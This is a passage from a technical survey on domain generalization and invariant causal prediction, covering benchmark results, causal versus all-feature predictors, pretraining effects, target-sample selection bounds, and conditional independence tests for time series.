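For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite that runs 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same rules. No algorithm systematically beat ordinary training. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the comparison showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. Evaluation can be inconsistent in how settings such as the strength of a penalty are chosen, as it was in the first test of IRM on coloured digits.

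More recent results look similar. Nguyen and colleagues list these accuracies on PACS, where each column is the target and the other three styles are the sources:

| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 83.0% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| MMD | 84.0% | 74.8% | 95.7% | 71.1% | 81.4% |
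| CORAL | 85.2% | 76.6% | 95.1% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | 87.4% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| GMoE | 89.9% | 83.7% | 98.9% | 76.7% | 87.3% |

IRM does worse than ordinary training on all four targets, by six points on sketches. MMD and CORAL, which match representations across the sources, don't beat ordinary training on average either. Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across sources, gains 1.7 points, so some kinds of matching can help. GMoE gains the most, and it has no invariance penalty but replaces parts of the network with specialized experts. The network seems to matter more here than the penalty.

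Average accuracy across target domains may be the wrong score for methods designed to perform well in the worst case. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) report that their method, which tries to separate the label's causes from its effects, had competitive average accuracy and did better than its rivals in the worst domain. However, they cite earlier tests in which ordinary training often had the best worst-domain accuracy too.

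### Causal features against all features

The columns of a table can often be sorted into causes and effects of a label, which nobody can do with pixels. Nastl and Hardt (2024) therefore use tabular data in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, the most direct test so far of the advice to predict from causes. They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, a model predicts whether a person's income is high or low, the domains are US census divisions, and the target is New England. In another, the model predicts unemployment, the domains are education levels, and the target is people without a high school diploma.

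For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that may affect the label, even if the label may affect them in return.
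- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, and it is hard to argue that it is also a cause.

In the income task, Nastl and Hardt count age, gender, race and place of birth as causal. Education and occupation are only arguably causal, because people need some income to pay for tuition, and income from other sources can influence the choice of work. Enrolment in Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, is anti-causal. Marital status is in none of these groups.

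The strict definition leaves few features in some tasks:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt then trained tree ensembles, neural networks and domain generalization methods on each set of features. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data, without using target data. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

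In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the source domains and the target, up to statistical error. The models with arguably causal features came second in every task. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

The size of the difference varies a lot between tasks. For income, the accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot run from roughly 70% to 80% in the source domains and from 60% to 80% in New England. For diabetes, the accuracies within each domain differ by only about one percentage point, lying near 87.5% in the sources and 83% in the target, so ranking them has little practical meaning.

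Causal features started from lower accuracy and generally did not reduce the drop in accuracy in a new domain. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority label, so its accuracy changed only with the frequency of that label.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the label, and adding them to the causal features improved target accuracy in all five. Models that used only anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction in the source domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Target predictions also improve in the four-feature example when X4, an effect of the label with a stable mechanism, is added to the label's parents.

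Eight tasks had enough source domains to run five algorithms designed to find invariant features, including IRM and risk extrapolation. None of the five beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned at least one feature in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from patterns of statistical independence, returned causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, the causes it returned included the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is an effect of being unemployed.

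Nastl and Hardt tested whether a few wrong causal labels could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset did significantly better than all features. The exceptions came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where dropping the column for the tested skill raised target accuracy. That column is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions don't support the case for causal features. However, the 23 income features have about 8.4 million subsets, so the 500 random draws cover about one in 17,000 and could easily miss a good invariant set.

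To explain why using all features might do best, Nastl and Hardt suggest that if the domains are reweightings of one another, with every weight positive, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. In the influenza example, January is a reweighting of July, but the best guess for a patient with a fever differs between the two months.

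### Were these the right causal features?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the study tests causal features whose relation to the label isn't stable. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they reexamined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains. Many of the features with the largest changes were supposed causes, such as race and place of birth in the income task. For many of the other features, the relation hardly changed. A model that uses all features can rely on the stable ones, so its better performance is unsurprising.

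Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels are wrong or that there are hidden common causes. But if the measurements are taken one feature at a time, a true cause can also show a large change because another cause has shifted. In the four-feature example, the label's distribution given X1 alone changes whenever X2 shifts, although X1 and X2 together are an invariant set. The measurements therefore show that the label's relation to single causal features can be unstable, but not that race or place of birth is wrongly labelled as causal. The tables may well omit some causes, as in the example of the flats.

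If the tables omit causes, the theory still holds but is harder to use. Nastl and Hardt consulted the literature for 16 ordinary datasets and found no set of causal features that gave an advantage in any of them.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with

Y = aX + s·(b·R) + noise

where X is the causal feature, R is a list of other features, and s is 1 in the source domain. All features do best if s stays at 1 in the target, and X alone does best if s becomes −1. We can work out where the order changes. Suppose that X and R are independent, the noise has variance 1, and b·R has mean zero and variance B. The risk with X alone is then 1 + s²B, while the risk with all features is 1 + (1 − s)²B. Dropping R therefore pays only if s falls below 1/2, which means that the relation has to lose more than half its strength.

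This simulation concerns stability and provides little evidence about causation. R appears in the equation for the label, so R is also a cause of the label by the definition of a structural causal model, and changing s changes the label's mechanism.

Mild shifts could explain the results even if all the causal labels were right. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the highest target accuracy only after a strong shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) had found something similar by adding spurious correlations to medical data. Domain generalization methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the correlation was extreme and then reversed in the target, which made ordinary training worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

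### Do the benchmarks penalize spurious features?

A test can show the benefit of removing a spurious feature only if that feature does harm in the target. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many widely used benchmarks don't meet this condition. Their evidence is a pattern called "accuracy on the line". When many models' target accuracies are plotted against their source accuracies, the points lie close to a rising line, so models that do better in the sources also tend to do better in the target. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal dependence on spurious correlations, and show that a strong positive relation shouldn't appear under those conditions, yet it appears in most current benchmarks.

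The four-feature example shows how this can happen. At t = 1, the predictor with all four features has the lowest risk of the predictors compared earlier, in both the source and the target, although X3 is spurious. A benchmark with this target would therefore favor using X3. At t = 3, the same predictor still has the lowest source risk, but it does worse in the target than the predictor that uses only the parents, so of the two targets, only this one could show a benefit from leaving X3 out.

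*Spawrious* (2023) makes a related criticism of dataset design. Most DomainBed datasets contain no deliberate spurious correlation that changes in the target domain. Waterbirds has one but lacks an unseen domain. The coloured digits have both but are too simple to represent real images.

An overall rise in target accuracy with source accuracy can also hide failures on part of the target data. Suppose three models have source accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. Their accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90% on one half of the target images, and 50%, 45% and 40% on the other half. Overall target accuracy then rises from 55% to 60% to 65%, even though accuracy on the second half falls. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based method, OODSelect, to search for such subsets. They found coherent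 groups of images in widely used benchmarks where higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. Some of these groups contained more than half of the target set.

The search selects for groups that show a falling line, so we can't use it to estimate how common such groups would be in an ordinary sample of users or patients. But it shows that good average performance is weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on spurious features. For a hospital, the relevant group might be all patients scanned on one type of machine.

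Testing only on datasets where spurious features do harm is the right way to compare methods for handling harmful shifts. But this selects cases where ordinary training is likely to struggle, and it doesn't show how often such shifts occur. If most natural datasets lack them, ordinary training is a sensible default for similar problems. Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods have to supply real datasets where those methods succeed. They name two candidates from medicine: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospitals that have changed their record systems.

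### How much is due to pretraining?

Accuracy on DomainBed has risen a lot since 2020, but most recent methods also start from much stronger networks. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to give each image a vector close to that of its caption. It can therefore classify an image without any source data, by picking the label whose vector is closest.

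In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the final accuracy was already present at this stage. Before any training on the sources, they measured how close each target image's vector was to the vector of its correct label, such as "a photo of a bird". They then trained on the sources with a recent method and measured accuracy in the target. Accuracy was close to perfect for images that had started close to their label, and could be almost zero for those that had started far from it. An image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 400 million web images predicted accuracy much less well.

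They then split five DomainBed datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. On the well-aligned images, recent methods did very well and sometimes beat a model trained on the target domain. On the poorly aligned images, every method did badly, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. Some images are probably harder for any model, which could explain part of the pattern. But if newer methods had become better at learning general features from the source domains, we would expect them to improve on the poorly aligned images, where pretraining helps less.

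The targets may also no longer be unseen. Sketches, cartoons and paintings are common on the web, so a training set of web images probably includes all the styles in PACS. Teterwak and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that having the test domains in the pretraining data substantially affects accuracy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the domains within a standard benchmark are not well separated, and that CLIP does well on them without training on the sources. It gives contamination of the pretraining data as a possible reason.

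Large-scale pretraining therefore makes these benchmarks less informative about invariance. A high score may mean that a method found stable features in the three source domains, or that the network was pretrained on data resembling the target domain. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, because some critical applications need more protection against spurious correlations.

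### The margin between candidates

To choose between predictors without knowing the size of the shift, Kostin and colleagues give the learner a few labelled target examples, which makes the problem domain adaptation. The learner starts with several candidate predictors, each a linear regression on a different subset of the features, trained on the sources. The margin of a candidate is

Δ = (its risk in the target) − (risk of the best candidate in the target)

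A large margin means that a wrong choice is costly but easy to detect.

Take two candidates from the four-feature example, the best invariant predictor, which uses X1, X2 and X4, and the ordinary predictor, which uses all four features. Their target risks are 1/2 and 1/3 + t²/9, so the margin of the worse one is the absolute value of 1/6 − t²/9:

| Shift t | Better candidate | Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
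| 0 | All four features | 0.167 | 6 |
| 1 | All four features | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.2 | All four features | 0.007 | 150 |
| 1.5 | X1, X2, X4 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 2 | X1, X2, X4 | 0.278 | 3.6 |
| 3 | X1, X2, X4 | 0.833 | 1.2 |

The last column shows, up to a constant factor, how the required number of target examples grows. This number rises without limit near t = 1.22, but the two risks are equal there, so it makes no difference which candidate we choose.

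A short calculation shows where 1/Δ comes from. Suppose one candidate, g, is the best possible predictor in the target, and its error e = Y − g has variance σ² and is independent of the features. Let h be the other candidate. On a single example, the squared error of h exceeds that of g by

(h − g)² − 2(h − g)e

The average of this difference is Δ, which here equals the average of (h − g)². The second term has mean zero and variance 4σ²Δ, so over n examples it adds noise of about 2σ√(Δ/n). This noise is smaller than Δ once n exceeds 4σ²/Δ.

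The calculation assumes that g is the best possible predictor. If both candidates are far from the best, they can have nearly equal risks and still make very different predictions, which makes the comparison much noisier. Picking the candidate with the lower observed error may then require about 1/Δ² examples. For Δ = 0.01, that is 10,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

### The two-step algorithm

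Kostin and colleagues designed a procedure that needs only about 1/Δ examples when the conditions are right. It splits the n labelled target examples into two halves and works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary linear regression to the first half. Keep only those candidates whose predictions are close to the regression's, within a mean squared difference of order d/n, where d is the number of features. If no candidate is left, return the regression.
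2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into an aggregate, for instance a weighted average that gives more weight to candidates with lower error. Drop every candidate whose mean squared distance from the aggregate is more than about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates left. Repeat until nothing changes and return the aggregate. If a round drops every candidate, return the one that was closest to the aggregate.

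The first step protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse with source data than without it. The second step uses an aggregate because averaging predictors is more reliable than choosing one. With n examples, the best methods for combining M predictors have a risk within about log(M)/n of the best predictor's risk, while choosing the predictor with the lowest observed error guarantees only a gap of about √(log(M)/n). With 8 candidates and 100 examples, these gaps are 0.02 and 0.14, again ignoring constants.

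With probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk of the result in the target is at most the smaller of

C(d + log(1/α))/n and ε* + Δ_max + 3r

Here C is a constant. The first quantity is the usual guarantee for regression on the target examples alone, so the procedure never does worse, up to constants, than one that ignores the sources. In the second, ε* is the excess risk of the best candidate, and Δ_max is the largest margin among the candidates that the procedure can't rule out. With enough target examples and well-separated candidates, Δ_max is zero. The term r comes from having limited source data.

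When Δ_max and r are negligible, the number of target examples the procedure needs no longer depends on how low an excess risk we want. With ten features, a regression on target data alone needs about 1,000 examples for an excess risk of 0.01, and 10,000 for 0.001, ignoring constants. The procedure needs on the order of d log d examples in both cases, provided one of the candidates reaches that excess risk. The d log d minimum also applies when 1/Δ is tiny, as it is for large shifts.

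Large shifts also require more source data, because the term r grows with the distance between the two feature distributions and with the risk of the worst candidate. In the four-feature example, both grow as t², so r is roughly proportional to t²/√n_P, where n_P is the number of source examples. Doubling a large shift then requires about 16 times as much source data to keep r the same.

For two candidates, the guarantee also requires the better one's excess risk to be either smaller than the margin by some constant factor or at most of order 1/n. In the four-feature example, the first condition can hold only for t below 0.87 or above 1.73. In the range around the crossover, even where the invariant predictor is the better candidate, its excess risk of 1/6 is too large relative to the margin.

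### Why fewer than 1/Δ examples are not enough

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can succeed with fewer examples. Suppose there are two candidates and unlimited source data. If n is below a constant times 1/Δ, then for every method that picks one of the two, there is a source and a target for which it has a constant probability of picking the worse one. A method that can return other predictors still has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with constant probability for some source and target.

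The reason is that two targets can look almost the same and still favour different candidates. If the best predictions in two targets differ by Δ in mean squared distance and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², each example provides on average Δ/(2σ²) of evidence (in Kullback-Leibler divergence) about which target it came from. With far fewer than 1/Δ examples, the total evidence is too small to tell the targets apart.

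Causal knowledge can't produce a reliable gain when n is smaller than 1/Δ, but the possible gain there is small. The margin in that range is less than 1/n, so a wrong choice raises the error by less than about 1/n.

With more candidates, a large shift separates them into groups. In the earlier case where the sources differ only in X1, eight subsets look invariant, but only {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} have a target risk that doesn't grow with t. If t is large, a few target examples are enough to reject the other six. But t may have to be quite large, since {X1, X3, X4} does better than the parents until t reaches about 3.9. A larger shift doesn't make it easier to choose between the two stable sets, because their risks always differ by 1/2.

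Simulations of this example with 1,000 source examples and 4 or 8 target examples agree with the theory. The procedure selected the predictor with all features for small shifts and the one with {X1, X2, X4} for large shifts. At medium shifts, four target examples were too few, and the result was worse than the invariant predictor. This loss was larger when the procedure started from all 16 subsets than from only the two best candidates, so causal knowledge helped most at medium shifts. With eight target examples, most of the loss disappeared.

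### Experiments with a light tunnel and with genes

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source, two polarizing filters and several sensors. Its physics is well understood, so the true causal graph is known. The task was to predict one sensor reading from eight other variables. The three source domains had 10,000 measurements each, and the target was a new domain in which the experimenters had changed a different part of the device. The candidates were the subsets of the eight variables that passed ICP's test in the source domains.

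Over 50 runs, with 6,000 target measurements held out for testing, ordinary training on the sources had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then a regression on the features that ICP returned. Invariance therefore helped in this case, where the shift was strong and the causal structure was mostly intact. The two-step procedure reached a low error with few target examples, and as their number grew, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest observed error.

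A second experiment used photographs from inside the tunnel. The task was to predict the brightness of the light from CLIP's 512-number description of each picture. The three source domains, chosen from ten, differed only in the camera's aperture and shutter speed. Kostin and colleagues applied ordinary training, IRM and group distributionally robust optimization to each of the seven combinations of sources, which gave 21 candidates. When trained on all three sources, the three methods produced very similar models with high error in the target. The sources were too much alike, and the CLIP features too flexible, for the invariance penalty to make a difference. With target labels, only the two-step procedure consistently performed about as well as the better of two options, the best candidate or a model trained on the target examples. Picking the candidate with the lowest observed error led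 to negative transfer.

In both experiments, the cutoffs for dropping candidates came from an estimate of the noise in the target data. Kostin and colleagues say this choice of cutoffs worked best in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The third dataset records gene activity in human cells, with a different gene suppressed in each domain. Kostin and colleagues took the ten most active genes and predicted one of them from the other nine. They used four source domains and chose the domain with the largest shift as the target. They used between 5 and 60 target examples for learning and 62 for testing. ICP rejected every subset of the features, probably because many unobserved genes act as hidden common causes and some relations aren't linear. The candidates were therefore all 512 subsets, the same ones someone with no causal knowledge would use.

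## Can invariance be checked in time-ordered data?

In the gene data, the experimenters knew which domain each cell belonged to because they had suppressed a different gene in each domain. Exchange rates and a patient's glucose readings each come as one long sequence, with no markers showing where one domain ends and the next begins. Consecutive observations also resemble each other, so 250 daily observations can contain much less information than 250 independent ones.

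Finally, the earlier counts of how many source domains a guarantee needs assume that we can draw domains independently from a population. We have only one history, so we can't draw a second, independent version of the 2008 crisis. Replacing daily records with hourly ones gives more detail about the same crises but doesn't add new ones.

### Invariant causal prediction for a single sequence

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, adapt ICP, the subset search described earlier, to a sequence with unknown domains. They call a subset S of the features invariant if one linear equation fits the whole record:

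Y_t = μ + β·X_t^S + ε_t, for t = 1, …, n

The noise terms ε_t must be independent draws from a single normal distribution, and they must be independent of the features in S. The features themselves can drift, jump or depend on their own past. ICP still returns the features that all the passing subsets have in common, but it tests each subset in a new way:

1. Fit one linear regression to the whole record. Take the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and fitted labels, and divide them by their overall size.
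2. Calculate how much the residuals differ between stretches of the record.
3. Simulate how large this difference would be if the subset were invariant, and reject the subset if the real difference is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

The third step works because the scaled residuals of an invariant subset have a known distribution. They equal

Mε / ‖Mε‖

where M is a matrix that removes everything a linear combination of the features in S can explain. The coefficients β drop out because M removes their contribution, and the division cancels the unknown noise variance. We can therefore draw ε from a standard normal distribution as often as we like. This keeps the rate of false rejections at 5% for any measure of difference in the second step, so the choice of measure affects only the power, meaning the probability of rejecting a subset that isn't invariant.

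ICP therefore keeps its usual guarantee, a 95% probability of returning only the label's parents, if the label's mechanism never changes and the label doesn't influence its own causes. If there are hidden common causes, ICP may also return indirect causes, under some further assumptions.

An empty output can mean that nothing disturbed the features during the record. Pfister and colleagues also define the output as empty when every subset fails, which should happen if the label's own mechanism changed. To learn whether an invariant predictor exists, we therefore have to look at which subsets passed.

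### Changes that the residuals hide

Suppose the label equals X plus noise for the first 100 observations and −X plus noise for the next 100, where X has the same distribution throughout and is symmetric about zero. The pooled regression gives a slope of about zero, so the residuals are almost the same as the labels. Because the labels have the same distribution in both halves, a plot of the residuals against time shows nothing unusual, although the relation has reversed. The change appears when we regress the residuals on X separately in each half, which gives slopes of about 1 and −1.

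This example from Pfister and colleagues shows why comparing the mean and variance of the residuals over time isn't enough, although it is faster. Their main method fits a regression to the residuals in each block of time, then tests separately for differences in the coefficients and in the noise variance, each at half the significance level. The older Chow test checks both together by measuring how well one block's regression predicts another block. It is less sensitive to changes in the coefficients, because a change of b raises the squared prediction error by only about b². Ignoring constants, with 10,000 observations the separate tests can detect coefficient changes down to about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the combined test.

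### Where to cut the record

Comparing blocks requires deciding where they begin and end. Suppose a slope changes permanently halfway through 500 days of data, but we cut the record at day 125. The later block mixes 125 days from before the change with 250 from after it, so the two estimated slopes differ by only about two thirds of the true change. Now suppose the slope changes on day 126 and changes back after day 375. If we cut the record in the middle, each half contains 125 days with each slope, and the two estimated slopes are the same on average, however large the change.

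Pfister and colleagues warn that choosing the cuts with a change-point detector, an algorithm that looks for sudden shifts in a series, can invalidate ICP's guarantee unless the detector uses only the label, which may not reveal changes in the features. They instead place a regular grid over the record and consider every block that starts and ends at grid points. A grid with ten interior points gives 66 blocks, including the whole record. The test statistic is either the largest difference between two blocks or the sum of all the differences. The simulation calculates the same statistic, so it accounts for the number of comparisons and the overlap between blocks.

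In simulations with 100 to 500 observations and two unknown change points, this grid did almost as well as the true change points, particularly with the sum. Extra cuts can work better than cutting only at the true change points. In a series of 200 observations with changes after 15 and 30, cutting only at those points identified one of the two parents in about 20% of runs. Further cuts in the long final stretch raised this rate by adding comparisons with the short early blocks, but too many cuts made the blocks too small to compare.

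Even a temporary change can be enough. In another simulation, a single large shock to one variable could reveal which way the causation ran, because the shock's effects spread to the other variables through their equations.

### Lags and an application to monetary policy

The label often depends on its own past, which violates the requirement of independent noise. Pfister and colleagues handle this by adding the last p values of every variable, including the label, to each regression. ICP then searches only for causes that act within the same time step. If p is too small, the noise remains dependent, and if it is too large, the tests lose power. Choosing p based on the results can also invalidate the stated error rate.

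Their application looks for causes of changes in the euro-Swiss franc exchange rate, using monthly data from January 1999 to January 2017. Six of the nine candidate features describe the Swiss National Bank's policy, and three describe economic conditions. Once the regressions included lags, the mean and the coefficients were fairly stable, and tests for changes in them couldn't reject even the empty subset. The residual variance did change, so the analysis used five tests that can detect this. With four lags, three of the tests identified two causes at the 5% level: the share of foreign currency investments in the bank's assets, and Swiss GDP.

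Both results are plausible, and Pfister and colleagues present them as an illustration. But the 5% level doesn't account for choosing the tests after seeing which kind of change was present. The central bank may also buy foreign currency because the franc is rising, in which case the label influences one of its supposed causes within the month. The GDP series has a similar problem because it is converted to euros at the month's average exchange rate, so a stronger franc automatically raises it.

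Stable coefficients over 18 years might suggest that the relation is invariant, but they are weak evidence if the tests could have missed a large change.

### How large a change can go unnoticed?

Suppose we estimate a regression slope in two windows of 250 days, about one trading year each. The predictor and the noise both have variance 1, and the days are independent. The slope in each window then has a standard error of 1/√250, and the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of √(2/250), or about 0.089. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the estimated difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen with 80% probability, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

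(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.089 ≈ 0.25

Now suppose the predictor and the residual each follow a first-order autoregression, in which today's value is a fixed fraction of yesterday's plus new noise. Let r be the product of their lag-one autocorrelations, which are the correlations between one day and the next. The error in the slope is an average of daily products of predictor and residual, and two such products k days apart have correlation r^k. This multiplies the variance of the slope by

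1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

For r = 0.5 the factor is 3, so 250 days are worth only about 83 independent ones, and the smallest change we can reliably detect rises to about 0.43. The table gives this figure for other window lengths:

| Days in each window | Independent days | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

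Whether a change of 0.25 is large depends on the slope. In fields such as finance, where even good predictors are weak, the slope might be only 0.1. If it reversed to −0.1, the test with 250-day windows would miss the reversal 39% of the time if days were independent and 75% of the time if r = 0.5. Longer windows help if the slope changes only once, at the boundary between them, but a ten-year window is likely to contain several changes.

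A test that doesn't reject is weak evidence of invariance. The 5% level limits how often the test rejects a stable relation, but anyone who plans to rely on the relation needs to know how often the test accepts an unstable one. A missed change can also cause larger errors later than it did in the tested data. If the slope changes by 0.25 and we keep using the old one, the squared error rises by only about 0.06 while the predictor's distribution stays the same. If the predictor's mean then moves up by three standard deviations, the increase grows to about 0.6.

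Ignoring dependence causes the opposite mistake of rejecting invariance too often. With r = 0.5, the true standard error is √3 times the one in the usual formula, so a nominal 5% test rejects a perfectly stable relation about 26% of the time. ICP can then reject the true parents and return a false cause.

Modelling the dependence can solve both problems. If the predictor and the residual each have a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.71, then r = 0.5, and adding one lag each of the predictor and the label to the regression leaves independent noise. The detectable change in the slope falls back to about 0.25. This works only if one lag captures the dependence.

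### Why no test works without assumptions

Invariance is hard to check even when the observations are independent and the domains are known. It means that the label is independent of the domain given the features, and *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no test of conditional independence is both valid and useful in general.

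Shah and Peters's theorem applies to any three variables with a joint density. Suppose a test of whether the first two are independent given the third rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in which they are. Then it also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in which they are dependent given the third. A 5% test of this kind is therefore no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random one time in 20. The theorem holds for every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. They note that it also covers tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal, which is the question when comparing two domains.

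Suppose temperature depends on altitude differently at the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, so altitude is not an invariant set. Now imagine that the tenth decimal of each station's altitude is even in Austria and odd in Switzerland, and a single rule determines the temperature from the full altitude, including that decimal. Altitude is then an invariant set, because the exact altitude reveals the country. Yet the data look almost the same as in the original case. We could check the tenth decimal, but the country could be encoded in any other decimal, or in a more complicated pattern. A test that is valid in all these imagined worlds can't reject invariance in the original case.

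The obstacle disappears if the features take only a few values. With a single yes-or-no feature, we can compare the label's distribution between domains separately for each value. We can also test whether two variables are independent without conditioning on a third, by shuffling one of them to see how the test statistic behaves when there is no relation.

With continuous features, we have to rule out some unusual data distributions in advance. Pfister and colleagues assume a linear relation with normal noise, so their test may reject an invariant relation that isn't linear. For example, suppose the label's mean is always X², but X stays near 1 in the early years and near 2 in the later ones. The fitted slopes are then about 2 and 4, so the test rejects invariance even though the relation never changed.

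Shah and Peters propose a weaker assumption, that we can estimate certain averages well. To test invariance across two domains, their generalised covariance measure (GCM) predicts the label and the domain from the features in two regressions, then tests whether their residuals are correlated. Any regression method works if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. If both regressions improve at the same rate, each one's root mean squared error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 when n is 10,000.

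The GCM doesn't detect every violation. In the earlier example where the slope reverses from 1 to −1, the label is higher in the first half when X is positive and lower when X is negative. These differences cancel on average, so the residuals are uncorrelated. Multiplying the residual products by X before averaging would reveal the change, but we'd have to choose this weighting without looking at the test data.

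### Tests for series that change over time

The GCM assumes independent observations from one distribution. Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025), in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, extend it to a single nonstationary series, whose distribution changes over time. Their test checks whether two variables are independent given the features at every point in time. It predicts both variables from the features, using regressions that can change over time, and multiplies the two residuals at each time point. It then computes a running total of these products and takes its largest absolute value. A dependence that is positive in the first half of the series and negative in the second would cancel in the final total but not in the total at the midpoint. The test sets its rejection threshold by simulating normal noise whose variance follows that of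 the products.

For large samples, the false rejection rate is guaranteed to be at most α, uniformly over all processes that meet three conditions. The influence of past shocks must fade fast enough, the total change over the record must be limited, and the regressions must become accurate fast enough.

In simulations with 250 to 1,000 observations, the new test rejected true hypotheses about 5% of the time, as intended, while the original GCM and another residual-based test rejected them too often. Each setting had only 100 runs, so a true rate of 5% could easily appear as anything from 1% to 9%. In a harder case in the supplement, both variables depend on the features through the same function. When this function became more complicated as the sample grew, the new test also rejected too often, because the two regressions made similar errors in the same places, which left the residuals correlated.

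In *Conditional Independence Testing in Time Series*, Shi and Shah (2026) test whether the history of one variable helps predict the next value of a second, given the second variable's own history and any other observed variables. Economists use the term Granger non-causality for the hypothesis that it doesn't help. The test again multiplies two residuals, one from predicting the second variable's next value and one from predicting features of the first variable's history, such as its recent values and their powers.

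Because neighbouring observations are dependent, setting some aside for testing doesn't make them independent of the training data. Shi and Shah therefore fit the regressions to the whole series and assume that deleting a short block would barely change the fit. They also assume that the regressions are accurate enough and that dependence becomes negligible beyond a window that grows only logarithmically with the length of the series. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the false rejection rate approaches α as the series gets longer, even if the distribution changes over time.

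The main simulation used 2,500 time points and 1,000 runs. Both variables depended on the product of the label's last two values. All versions of the new test had false rejection rates close to 5%. Three standard linear tests of Granger causality rejected far too often, because a linear regression can't remove the effect of a product, so the residuals stay correlated. A weighted version of the GCM had the same problem when its regressions added up separate effects of each past value.

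Shi and Shah also analysed glucose readings from people with type 1 diabetes, and the results show how easily a test can miss a dependence. In a group of six people from 2020, recent physical activity helped predict the next five-minute change in glucose, given the history of glucose, insulin, meals and sleep, with a combined p-value of about 0.00002. Shi and Shah then repeatedly added random noise, which left the underlying relation between activity and glucose unchanged. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the glucose changes, the test detected the dependence in only 33% of repetitions. With twice as much noise, the rate fell to 10%.

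Both of these tests allow the regressions to change over time even when the hypothesis is true, so we can't use them to check whether a relation has stayed constant. Suppose we enter "before 2008" or "after 2008" as the candidate variable in the dynamic test. The date determines its value, so a regression that can change over time could predict it perfectly, leaving no residual to test. We can still use the tests to check whether a variable that fluctuates throughout the record, such as which of two scanners took an image, affects the label once we know the features.

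An older test, from Song and Wei's *Nonparametric Tests of Conditional Independence for Time Series* (2021), assumes even more about stability. It requires a strictly stationary series, whose joint distribution never changes, and assumes that only a fixed number of recent values matter. These assumptions let the test detect any form of conditional dependence with enough data, including forms that leave the residuals uncorrelated. But in a strictly stationary series, the relation between features and label is the same at all times, so assuming strict stationarity already means assuming invariance.

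### What past data can't rule out

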